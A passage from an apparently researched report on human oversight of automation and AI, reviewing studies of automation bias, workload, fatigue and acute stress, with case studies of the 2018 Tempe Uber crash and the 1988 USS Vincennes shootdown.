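The experiment found no overall effect of this kind. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects when the defect came before the visible failure in a round of three tasks, and 40% when it came after. This comparison is weaker than it looks because participants went through two rounds in the same order, so by the second round even those in the "before" group had already seen the agent fail.

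Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after the visible failure, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The researchers suggest that the renewed scrutiny may fade this quickly. The drop would fit Parasuraman and Manzey's account if a single success is enough to restore trust.

But the second figure, 9%, comes from only six people, and one more fix would have doubled it. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The drop is also too large to be explained by the effect of the failure wearing off, which should have returned participants to roughly the 39% they achieved without a recent failure. Chance or differences between the tasks may account for much of the gap, although it remained significant when the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

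The kind of failure may matter too. In the visible failures, a comment described what was wrong, so participants could repair the code without searching for the fault. This may have taught them to respond to warnings, but it gave them no practice in finding defects without warnings. Most participants were already making some checks, so extra effort would help only if it led to better checks.

After the researchers showed participants the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They made additional checks just as often as before but recognised defects better, and their confidence hardly changed. Some said the results had made them suspicious. Practice could also explain the improvement, because there was no comparison group that didn't see the results.

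A larger experiment tested what happens when an AI system keeps failing. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed data from five earlier studies, including this one, in which 100 people chose chess moves with AI advice. For one group, the advice was right 80% of the time for the first 20 decisions and 20% of the time for the last ten. These players made a good final choice about 70% of the time just before the change, 21% of the time in the five decisions after it, and 33% of the time in the last five.

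The moves players picked before seeing the advice did not get worse in the same way, so the fall came from the advice. Some of it was unavoidable because the players no longer had good advice. But their success rate was 21%, almost the same as the AI's, which suggests that many kept following it. Their later improvement suggests that people adapt when failures continue, though these players were still far from fully adapted after ten decisions.

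### Following wrong advice

The chess players had to discover that the AI had become unreliable, but the 1,339 Greek teachers in another trial had the evidence against the suggested mark in front of them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed each teacher one student's work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the student's five answers were right. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, so a fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. The others saw work with only one right answer, so a fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI system had.

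When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points away from the fair mark when they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.6 points away when they thought it came from AI. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. They found no significant difference between the labels when the suggestion was too lenient.

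The AI label therefore had a fairly small effect, and only in one direction. The harsh mark was three points below the fair one, and even teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.4 points away from the fair mark. Teachers may have marked closer to the suggested number whatever its source. The trial cannot confirm this, because every teacher saw a suggestion, and some may have had their own view of what the work deserved.

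Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief in the AI's ability. But teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague whether its mark was harsh or lenient, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so they may have been partly justifying a choice they had already made. The trial is better evidence that the AI label mattered than of why it did.

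*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) tested how AI support at several levels of quality changes people's judgement. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten patients. They saw each patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient would need emergency care. In some cases they also saw an AI prediction, AI notes on the relevant data, or both.

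Accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50–60%, and the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100%. A fall that large is possible only if scores can be negative, for instance because participants worried more about stable patients than about those in danger. The notes made little difference, even when they pointed to data that contradicted the prediction. One of the researchers said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen.

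This is automation bias, similar to the earlier example of the doctor and the sepsis score. The participants did not have to search for the contrary evidence, and the AI had even highlighted some of it. But nearly all were students working on simulated cases, so the experiment does not show how experienced nurses would respond at a bedside.

The studies that Liu reanalysed provide some evidence on experienced professionals. In three of these studies, people gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The table covers only cases in which the advice was wrong.

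| Task | Participants | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 | 51% | 34% |
| Dermatology | 223 | 51% | 44% |
| Trip planning | 258 | 47% | 46% |

These figures separate the harm done by bad advice from the difficulty of the cases. The dermatology participants got 49% of the misleading cases wrong without AI and 56% wrong with it, so the advice raised their error rate by only seven percentage points. It raised the art participants' error rate by 17 points and had almost no effect on trip planning.

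The dermatology participants, who averaged more than 15 years' experience in the field, resisted bad advice better than the people who judged art. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their answer about 85% of the time, compared with 67% for the art group. They also resisted good advice more, switching only 10% of the time when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, compared with 31% for the art group. Experience may explain these differences, but the two groups also did different tasks.

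Within the art group, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. In signal detection terms, some of them may have differed more in response criterion than in sensitivity.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, with an operator at the wheel as safety driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the operator's behaviour from video recorded inside the car.

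The operator had taken the same route 73 times with the automated system driving, and Uber's test cars had covered it about 50,000 times. While the car was moving on public roads that night, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's control tablet, but it recorded no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, police had concluded that she was watching a television show.

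The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it alternately classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It did not recognize that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then the car would have had to brake harder than Uber's design allowed, so the system waited a second and then sounded an alarm. The operator had looked down six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

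About 19 minutes earlier, the same operator had taken control within three seconds when the system warned her that it was disengaging. Like the programmers, she dealt with a failure when she was warned about it but missed one that came without a warning.

The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Her conduct fails even Moray and Inagaki's test, because watching the road was her main task and she had repeatedly looked away for longer than a driver safely could at that speed. Whether she looked away because of the car's good record is less certain. She may simply have been bored, and a single crash cannot show which explanation is right.

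Uber's decisions made her attention more important and gave her less help in keeping it. Volvo had built the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had them switched off whenever its automated system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its emergency braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

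Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but Uber did not use it to supervise operators properly. The operator had never been reprimanded and had earned a performance reward a few months earlier. The NTSB listed weak supervision, poor risk assessment and the lack of adequate measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

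After the crash, Uber made Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available while its own system was driving. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds.

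## How do workload and fatigue affect oversight?

People in the 1993 flight simulation missed many of the automation's failures only when they had other tasks to do. Those tasks increased their workload, which is the demand on a person's limited attention and time. Workload depends on the person as well as the task. Twenty alerts an hour may be a light load for a rested nurse but a heavy one for the same nurse at the end of a night shift.

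### Measuring workload

Researchers most often measure workload by asking people about it. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, the effort and frustration it involved, and how well they think they did. Researchers combine the ratings into a perceived workload score from 0 to 100. The questionnaire is cheap, but people usually fill it in afterwards from memory, and it doesn't measure their actual performance.

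Workload scores alone can be misleading, because the mode of automation that overseers find least demanding can also be the one in which they leave the most errors uncorrected. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 41 people each supervised four simulated drones that searched for soldiers. In the manual mode, the drones found targets and the person classified each one as friendly, enemy or neutral. In the most automated mode, the drones also classified the targets, and the person could review and correct their decisions. The average score on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire was 61 in the manual mode and 53 in the most automated one, and the share of targets correctly identified was 84% and 89% respectively. But whenever the drones helped with classification, they got two targets wrong per mission, and participants left the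 most of these errors uncorrected in the most automated mode.

Another method is to add a secondary task, such as clicking on an icon whenever it appears. If people respond more slowly, the main task is probably leaving them less spare attention. This can reveal strain even when performance on the main task still looks normal. However, the extra task adds to the workload that researchers are trying to measure, and people may ignore it.

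Researchers can track workload continuously, without interrupting anyone, by measuring physiological signs such as eye movements and variations in heart rate. But heart rate also changes with coffee, exercise or fear. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues caution in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) that these signs are not necessarily reliable or valid indicators of someone's mental state.

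### Too much work and too little

An overloaded overseer doesn't have enough time to review everything properly, however vigilant they are. If a developer supervises five coding agents that each produce a change every eight minutes, and a proper review takes two minutes, the developer would need ten minutes of reviewing in every eight. They would have to skip some reviews, shorten them or let the queue grow.

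An overseer with too little to do may stop following what the system is doing, and then has to work out the situation from scratch when it fails. Griffiths and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of older automation, which found that as automation took over more of a job, people's workload fell and their routine performance improved, but they understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect ("the higher the trees, the harder they fall"). It is the usual pattern, though there are exceptions.

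The National Research Council's *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997) presents a model by the psychologists Peter Hancock and Joel Warm in which people can adapt to a range of demands and perform progressively worse outside it. Szalma and Teo (2012), who tested a version of this model, explain that comfort declines at lower levels of stress than performance does. An overseer may therefore feel strained well before making more errors, so workload ratings are useful as an early warning but are a poor measure of reliability.

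### How tired people protect their main task

*Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* describes the psychologist Robert Hockey's compensatory control model, which explains how someone can be exhausted and still appear to be doing a good job. When a task is familiar and stress is low, people do it more or less automatically, with little effort. A mental process that Hockey calls the effort monitor detects when the task demands more than this automatic control can handle. A higher level of control then takes over, and the person may decide to try harder.

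People can protect their main task for a while by putting in extra effort, but this is tiring, so they save effort elsewhere. They narrow their attention, neglect secondary tasks and use rules of thumb, which are quicker but riskier than careful analysis. Hockey calls these hidden losses latent decrements. If the stress is intense or lasts too long, the main task suffers as well. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* describes the same process as a trade-off in which people give up comfort to keep working towards a goal.

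Under this model, checking a machine is easy to neglect. A tired developer with a new feature due at six o'clock may only skim the agent's code, because everyone will notice if the feature is late but probably nobody will notice the skimming. Skimming saves effort immediately, and it usually does no harm because the agent is usually right. The developer can look as productive as ever while the oversight gets steadily worse.

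However, the model predicts this only if the overseer treats checking as a secondary task. In one experiment, 32 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The experimenters warned them to check its diagnoses. After more than 20 hours awake, the students were more careful with the aid than when rested, but did worse on their secondary tasks. They seem to have protected checking as part of their main task.

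One weakness of the model is that it can explain almost any result. Researchers can attribute steady performance to extra effort and a decline to running out of effort. To test the model, they have to measure secondary-task performance or strain as well as performance on the main task.

### What sleep loss impairs

*Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* concludes that lack of sleep harms performance most on simple, monotonous tasks. *Performance on the Robotics On-Board Trainer (ROBoT-r) Spaceflight Simulation* reports that, over a night without sleep, participants got worse at a simple reaction-time test but slightly better at capturing a simulated spacecraft with a robotic arm. The arm was more interesting to operate, which may explain the difference. Practice may also have helped, although the researchers found little sign of it.

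But interest and effort do not offset every effect of sleep loss. A review by Harrison and Horne (2000) found that people who lose sleep for a short time can still do complex tasks with clear rules, but have more trouble dealing with unexpected events, revising a plan, ignoring distractions and communicating. *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance during a Change Signal Task* tested a simple form of replanning, in which people had to abandon the response they were preparing and make another when given a signal. Sleep loss roughly doubled their errors on trials where errors were normally unlikely, but not on trials where errors were already common.

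None of these experiments involved checking an AI system. If the findings also apply to AI oversight, tired overseers, such as safety drivers, could have trouble both monitoring a system and intervening. Monitoring a reliable system is monotonous, and intervening means abandoning the expectation that it will work.

### Searching the seabed after a night without sleep

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) studied sleep loss in people who work with an automated detection system. The participants were 36 active-duty military personnel trained to search sonar images of the ocean floor for dangerous objects. An automatic cueing system drew a dashed circle around anything that looked like the main type of target. Participants accepted or rejected each circle and searched for targets the system had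 missed. They also rated their confidence in each object they reported, on a scale of 1 to 5.

Each participant stayed awake for about 24 hours without caffeine and completed four sessions, at 7:00, 18:00, 0:30 and 7:00 the next morning. They worked without the cueing system in one of the first two sessions and with it in the other three. The system's accuracy stayed the same throughout, so it could not explain changes in people's behaviour.

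| With automatic cueing | Rested | 0:30 | 7:00 next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Average time taken (minutes) | 103 | 84 | 73 |
| Confidence in false alarms (1–5) | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
| Match between confidence and accuracy | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the system (1–7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |

When exhausted, participants worked faster and found about the same share of targets as when rested. They also accepted the system's wrong cues about as often, 27% of the time when rested and 23% at the end. But they became worse at judging whether their own decisions were correct. The fourth row of the table shows roughly how often a participant would give a higher confidence rating to a randomly chosen hit than to a randomly chosen false alarm. A score of 0.5 would mean that confidence was unrelated to accuracy. The score fell because participants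 became more confident in their false alarms, while their confidence in hits stayed about the same.

This matters because the navy uses confidence ratings to decide what to send to inspect or neutralise an object. It could also matter for AI oversight if an organisation relies on overseers to ask for a second opinion when they are unsure. A tired overseer might catch as many faults as usual but be worse at judging which of their decisions need checking.

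There is moderate evidence that people's confidence matched their accuracy less closely by the last session. The data were about five times as likely if the match had declined as if it had not. Because the tired sessions always came last, practice may have hidden some harm to detection, and people may have lost trust in the system because of longer use rather than fatigue. Each session had only five main targets, so individual hit rates are imprecise.

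The experiment also cannot show that the cueing system protected people from fatigue, because nobody worked without it at night. Rested participants found 78.7% of targets without it, almost the same as with it. Smith and colleagues think expertise and practice better explain the steady detection rate, partly because operators' performance in their earlier study was just as steady without cues.

### Which states predict a missed takeover?

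Griffiths and colleagues tested whether an overseer's state in the previous few minutes could predict how the overseer would handle the next failure, whereas the undersea study compared people at different times of day. The 204 participants, all students, worked as air traffic controllers in a simulation and had to stop aircraft from flying too close together. The automation resolved most of these conflicts by itself for half of the participants, while for the other half it highlighted aircraft that might be in conflict and left the decision to the participant. In both groups it missed six of 30 conflicts, which participants had to notice and resolve themselves.

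Every three minutes the simulation paused, and participants rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged each person's last two ratings before each failure and compared the result with that person's average for the whole experiment.

When a participant's workload was one point above that average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. Someone who normally resolved 80% of them would then resolve about 70%. A one-point rise in fatigue lowered the odds by a factor of 1.4. Across both groups, neither workload nor fatigue predicted how quickly people resolved the conflicts they did notice, but the amount of automation did. Participants whose automation normally resolved conflicts by itself took about 12 seconds longer.

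A rise in trust predicted better performance, which is surprising if trust makes people complacent. The researchers suggest that people may have trusted the automation more when they had learned to predict its mistakes.

These ratings are not yet a dependable warning signal. In a similar experiment from 2022, the researchers found that fatigue and trust predicted the speed of takeovers, while workload did not predict any of the outcomes. The new experiment did not reproduce those results in the group with the same automation. Both experiments tested several states against more than one outcome, so some of the relationships may be due to chance. Busy moments in the simulation could also have raised workload ratings and made conflicts harder to spot, which would mean that the traffic affected performance rather than the participant's state of mind.

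### Relying on AI when time is short

Time pressure raises workload without necessarily making anyone tired. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they faced a 10-second countdown on half of the images.

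The researchers measured reliance on the AI with this formula:

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

I is the expert's initial estimate, A is the AI's estimate and F is the expert's final estimate. If an expert first said 20%, the AI said 40% and the expert then said 30%, reliance would be 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the expert kept the initial estimate, and 1 means the expert adopted the AI's.

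Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant but modest increase. Some of the increase may not be reliance, because the formula counts any change from the first estimate, even one away from the AI's answer, and experts in a hurry may give less consistent estimates two weeks apart. A separate analysis also found that the AI's estimate had more weight under time pressure, though the experts' own estimates still counted slightly more.

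Relying more on the AI may have been reasonable, because the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with its advice, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when there was a countdown. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, roughly the share of tumour cells a tissue sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 cases, the AI's advice corrected an expert's mistake.

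These harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in each condition. The countdown may have made the resulting errors larger, since the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it and 19 without it. The researchers did not test this difference for significance because there were so few cases. A 10-second timer also only roughly reproduces the pressure pathologists face at work, which usually comes from a long queue of cases.

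### Supervising several agents

Developers who use AI agents increasingly run several at once, so they have more to review, are interrupted more often, and must remember what each agent is doing. *Fatigue-Related Effects in the Process of Task Interruption on Working Memory*, an experiment that did not involve automation, found that interruptions hurt people's performance more when they were tired.

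*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, shows that agents can reduce work and still be demanding to supervise. 83% of respondents said that agents reduced their workload, but half of all respondents reported both a reduced workload and at least five supervision activities that were very or extremely demanding. Respondents most often complained about reviewing code they had not written, keeping track of changes and not knowing whether the output was correct. Agents do much of the writing, so checking makes up a larger share of the developer's remaining work.

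Better displays solve only part of this problem. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested a control screen for parallel coding agents with 16 developers and concluded that making agents easier to coordinate and monitor does not by itself make their work easier to verify. A screen can show a developer which of five agents has finished, but the developer still has to read the code.

The term "AI brain fry" comes from a 2026 survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. It means mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of respondents who used AI said they had experienced it. ITPro reports rates of 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% among managers and leaders.

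*‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight described 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Respondents reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools but much lower productivity with four or more. Among those with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others.

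The survey relied on self-reports, so it did not measure whether tired workers missed more AI errors. Its question about brain fry also asked about fatigue caused by AI, so anyone who answered yes had to attribute their fatigue to AI. BCG has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises companies on adopting AI.

The survey also questioned people at only one point in time, so it cannot show which way causation runs. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* says that brain fry can increase errors and the intention to quit. But workers who are already exhausted may find oversight more demanding, and people with too much to do may turn to more AI tools. To find out whether supervising more agents causes more missed errors, researchers would have to randomly assign people different numbers of agents, plant errors in the agents' work and count how many each person missed.

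## What do acute stress and danger do to an overseer's judgement?

A sudden emergency can change how an overseer thinks within seconds, whereas fatigue builds up over hours. *Cognitive Impact and Psychophysiological Effects of Stress Using a Biomonitoring Platform* (Rodrigues, Paiva and colleagues, 2018) defines stress as an imbalance between the demands on a person and their ability to cope. Acute stress is the short, intense form, and it depends on appraisal, the person's own judgement of whether they can cope. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) explains that people who think they can cope treat an emergency as a challenge, which can sharpen their attention. People who think they cannot cope treat it as a threat, and they tend to remember less and organise their work less well.

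Acute stress is different from workload. Suppose two developers each see a coding agent start to delete a database, and only one of them knows there is a backup. They have the same task, but the one who doesn't know will probably be much more frightened. Chronic strain differs from both because it builds up over months or years and can persist on a quiet day.

### How danger affects thinking

Acute stress narrows people's attention. A paramedic absorbed in a procedure may not notice that the patient's pulse is weakening. Narrowed attention does little harm if the important information is where the person is looking, but evidence that an automated system is wrong may be on another screen.

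Under acute stress, people can hold less in working memory, the information they keep in mind while using it, so they find it harder to compare a system's output with several other facts. They also settle on an explanation sooner and then tend to look for evidence that supports it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments in which non-experts worked with AI under time pressure. People in a hurry departed less from the AI's answer when they saw it first, even if it was wrong. They were also less likely to change a decision they had made before seeing the AI's answer.

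Stress impairs habits less than judgement. Hou and colleagues cite an experiment in which paramedics treated a simulated heart patient. Under high stress, the paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. An overseer might likewise follow a practised shutdown procedure correctly after misjudging whether the system needed shutting down.

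Some people faced with danger do nothing at all. *A Conceptual Model of Behavior Under Stress, With Implications for Combat Training* (Kern, 1966) divides soldiers' reactions to prolonged danger into three stages. Soldiers respond at first mainly to the job, then mainly to the danger, and finally to neither. The change is gradual and can reverse if the danger eases. Kern based the stages on descriptions of combat and other emergencies, so they are a proposed model of how people break down, not an experimental result. The third stage would be hard to recognise in an overseer's records, because the stop button goes unpressed whether the person froze or never noticed the fault.

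### The inverted-U curve

According to the Yerkes-Dodson law, a popular account of stress, people perform best at a moderate level of arousal and worse above or below it. The law is named after Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, whose experiment, published in 1908, did not involve people or stressful work.

Yerkes and Dodson trained mice to enter a white box instead of a black one by giving them an electric shock when they chose wrongly. When the boxes were easy to tell apart, the mice learned faster as the shocks got stronger, but when the boxes were harder to tell apart, they learned fastest with shocks of medium strength.

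The experiment therefore produced the famous curve only for the harder tasks. It also measured how quickly a few mice learned something new, not how well people do a familiar job they have been trained for. Even if the curve applied to people, nobody could use it to predict an overseer's performance without knowing where it peaked for that person and task.

Complex work also involves several kinds of performance, and stress may improve one while harming another. Rodrigues and colleagues tested 11 Portuguese air traffic controllers, who had an average of 21 years' experience, on a simple task with letters on a screen. The controllers then gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of a panel that showed no reaction. Their average stress rating rose from 2.8 out of 10 at the start to 6.8. When they repeated the letter task, they responded faster but made more mistakes. The study had no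 comparison group, so practice could explain the extra speed.

### Soldiers who believed they were in danger

In the 1950s, a US Army research programme set out to measure how people perform when they are really afraid. *Human Psychophysiological Response to Stress* (Berkun, Bialek and Berry, 1959) describes the methods and first results, and *Experimental studies of psychological stress in man* (Berkun, Bialek and colleagues, 1962) gives a longer account. None of the experiments involved automation.

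The first attempts to put soldiers under stress in experiments failed. Soldiers crossed rope bridges about 60 feet above the ground while explosives went off and live rounds passed over their heads, and most of them said they had enjoyed it. In another experiment, one group went through three days and nights of harassment with little sleep and cold food, while a second group played cards in comfort. The two groups performed equally well, and the second tended to be more upset. The researchers concluded that soldiers did not believe the Army would really endanger them in peacetime. The same problem may affect simulator tests of AI overseers, because the overseers know that a simulated crash hurts nobody.

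The researchers then staged accidents. In one experiment, a soldier sat alone at a radio post in a canyon, reporting aircraft. After about 25 minutes, he heard on the radio that artillery shells were landing in the wrong place, and hidden explosives began to go off near him. His transmitter seemed to have failed. Headquarters said it had lost his position and could rescue him only if he repaired the radio. The repair was a disguised test, and the researchers timed each step. Control groups made the same repair without explosions, either to continue the exercise or to get food and water.

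Ten of the 29 soldiers in the emergency abandoned their posts, but none of the 40 in the control groups did. Those who stayed were no slower on average than the controls. But their times varied more on three of the four measures, so fear may have slowed some and sped up others.

In a second experiment, each soldier connected some wires and threw a switch, which set off an explosion in the canyon below. A voice over an intercom asked whether he had wired it correctly, then said a man was badly hurt. The soldier had to telephone for an ambulance, but the phone did not work and he had to repair it. One control group repaired the same phone to order rations, and another thought the repair was a test.

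The 28 soldiers in this emergency took the longest to start the repair, connect the wires by following a diagram and move wires to new terminals. The control group that thought it was taking a test was the fastest on all three. The emergency group was not significantly slower to press a button when a light came on, which suggests that fear did not slow every kind of response. *Performance Decrement under Psychological Stress* (Berkun, 1964) describes a third emergency, in which trainees believed that their aircraft was about to crash-land.

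In interviews after the telephone experiment, most of the soldiers said they had trouble concentrating on the instructions and had to reread them. One could not remove a screwed-on panel and did not think to use the screwdriver on the shelf beside him. Another convinced himself that the messages were for someone else and sat there. The soldiers' scores on an earlier reading test did not predict their performance, so poor reading is an unlikely explanation. Most felt calmer once they began working on the phone.

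These soldiers already knew something was wrong, so the experiments bear more on intervention than on monitoring. They suggest that an overseer could recognise a dangerous fault and still struggle with an unfamiliar procedure for stopping the system. But the soldiers had been in the Army for only a few weeks, and many felt unable to repair electrical equipment. More experienced people might do better, especially at steps they have rehearsed. The experiment with paramedics suggests that experience protects rehearsed steps more than it protects judgement.

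### Why researchers stopped staging emergencies

The soldiers had not agreed to the experiments. Berkun and colleagues argued that the experiments depended on surprise and that volunteers would not be typical soldiers. They chose men in good physical and mental health, watched or listened to them throughout, and had a psychologist explain the deception immediately afterwards. They interviewed the men again one or two weeks later and found no lasting distress. But the interviewers were the people who had deceived the men, and new recruits may have been reluctant to complain.

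Kubala and Warnick (1979), in *A Review of Selected Literature on Stresses Affecting Soldiers in Combat*, explain why such research became difficult. Professional and government rules came to require informed consent, so researchers had to tell participants what would happen to them and let them leave at any time. A soldier who knows the stray artillery is part of an experiment has little reason to fear it. Kubala and Warnick add that people who volunteer for stressful experiments probably tolerate stress better than others, so the results tend to underestimate its effects.

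Later researchers mostly used milder stress, such as loud noise or an impossible task, and many measured performance after the stress had ended. Kubala and Warnick concluded that this research was a poor basis for predicting how soldiers would perform in combat. It is probably no better for predicting how an overseer would react to an AI system that was about to kill someone. The best available evidence for that comes from real accidents.

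### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar and other data for the crew, had tracked it correctly from take-off. But the crew told their captain, Will Rogers, that the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards the ship.

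The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the crew's beliefs with the ship's data tapes.

| Time before the decision to fire | Recorded data | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 minutes | An aircraft takes off from Bandar Abbas | It may be hostile |
| About 4 minutes | It is climbing and sending a civilian code | It is an F-14 |
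| Last 20 to 30 seconds | It is still climbing, at about 12,000 feet | It is descending |

The crew had good reasons to be afraid. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats, and one of its two guns had jammed. Rogers turned the ship hard at 30 knots to aim the other gun, and the turn knocked over equipment in the control room. Iran also flew fighters from Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

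The first error was misidentifying the airliner. An operator selected it on a device that reads aircraft identification codes. The device's search area moved only when the operator moved it by hand, so it stayed near the airport as the airliner flew away. The device briefly received a code that Iranian F-14s used, probably from a military aircraft on the ground, and the operator attributed it to the airliner. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification.

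The second error concerned the altitude. The petty officer who coordinated information about aircraft became convinced that a fighter was attacking, and repeatedly announced that it was descending. By the end he was shouting. Rogers's adviser on air defence passed these reports to Rogers without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The adviser later said he had no reason to doubt his colleagues. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screens he used did not show altitude. He held his fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, the distance at which he had planned to shoot, but turned the firing key when it was about ten miles away.

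The inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. It suggested that the coordinator had decided what was happening and then made later information fit that view, which it called "scenario fulfillment". This closely resembles the tendency to settle on one explanation too soon.

### Was stress the cause?

The inquiry also considered two simpler explanations for the altitude reports, which leave room for doubt about the role of stress. The coordinator may have read out the aircraft's distance, which the others mistook for altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers on his display. Stress makes such slips more likely, but people also make them when calm.

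Five people at separate consoles remembered the aircraft descending. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) reports that Rogers asked the Navy's medical team how five people could have seen something that the data contradicted. Rogers later quoted the team's report as calling it "highly implausible" that all five would have the same distorted perception. If that is right, stress is a poor explanation for their matching memories.

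But Rogers had an interest in defending his crew. The five memories also may not have been independent, because the crew had heard the same announcements over their headsets. One man remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner reached only as it fell after the missiles hit it. He may have seen that number on his display and later remembered it as coming before the attack.

Roberts also describes a theory that the Aegis system had swapped the airliner's track number with that of an American attack aircraft that really was descending. The crew would then have read the display correctly but for the wrong aircraft. The inquiry ruled out two aircraft sharing the airliner's number at the same time, but this does not exclude a swap. If a swap happened, clearer track numbers would have helped the crew more than staying calmer.

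It is also uncertain whether the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this one report was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered.

So the *Vincennes* is strong evidence that correct data can fail to reach the person making a decision, even when it is on a display in the same room, but weaker evidence that stress was the reason. The crew also had to interpret the system's data themselves to work out what kind of aircraft they were tracking, whereas many overseers of AI check a conclusion the system has already reached. Unlike most of the errors described so far, the crew's was closer to a false alarm than a miss, since they acted against a harmless aircraft.

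### Startle on Air France 447

The *Vincennes* crew expected an attack, but an overseer may have to take over from a system that has worked without trouble for hours. Startle is an involuntary reaction to a sudden, intense event, while surprise comes from finding that a situation differs from what one expected. A pilot can experience both when the autopilot switches itself off.

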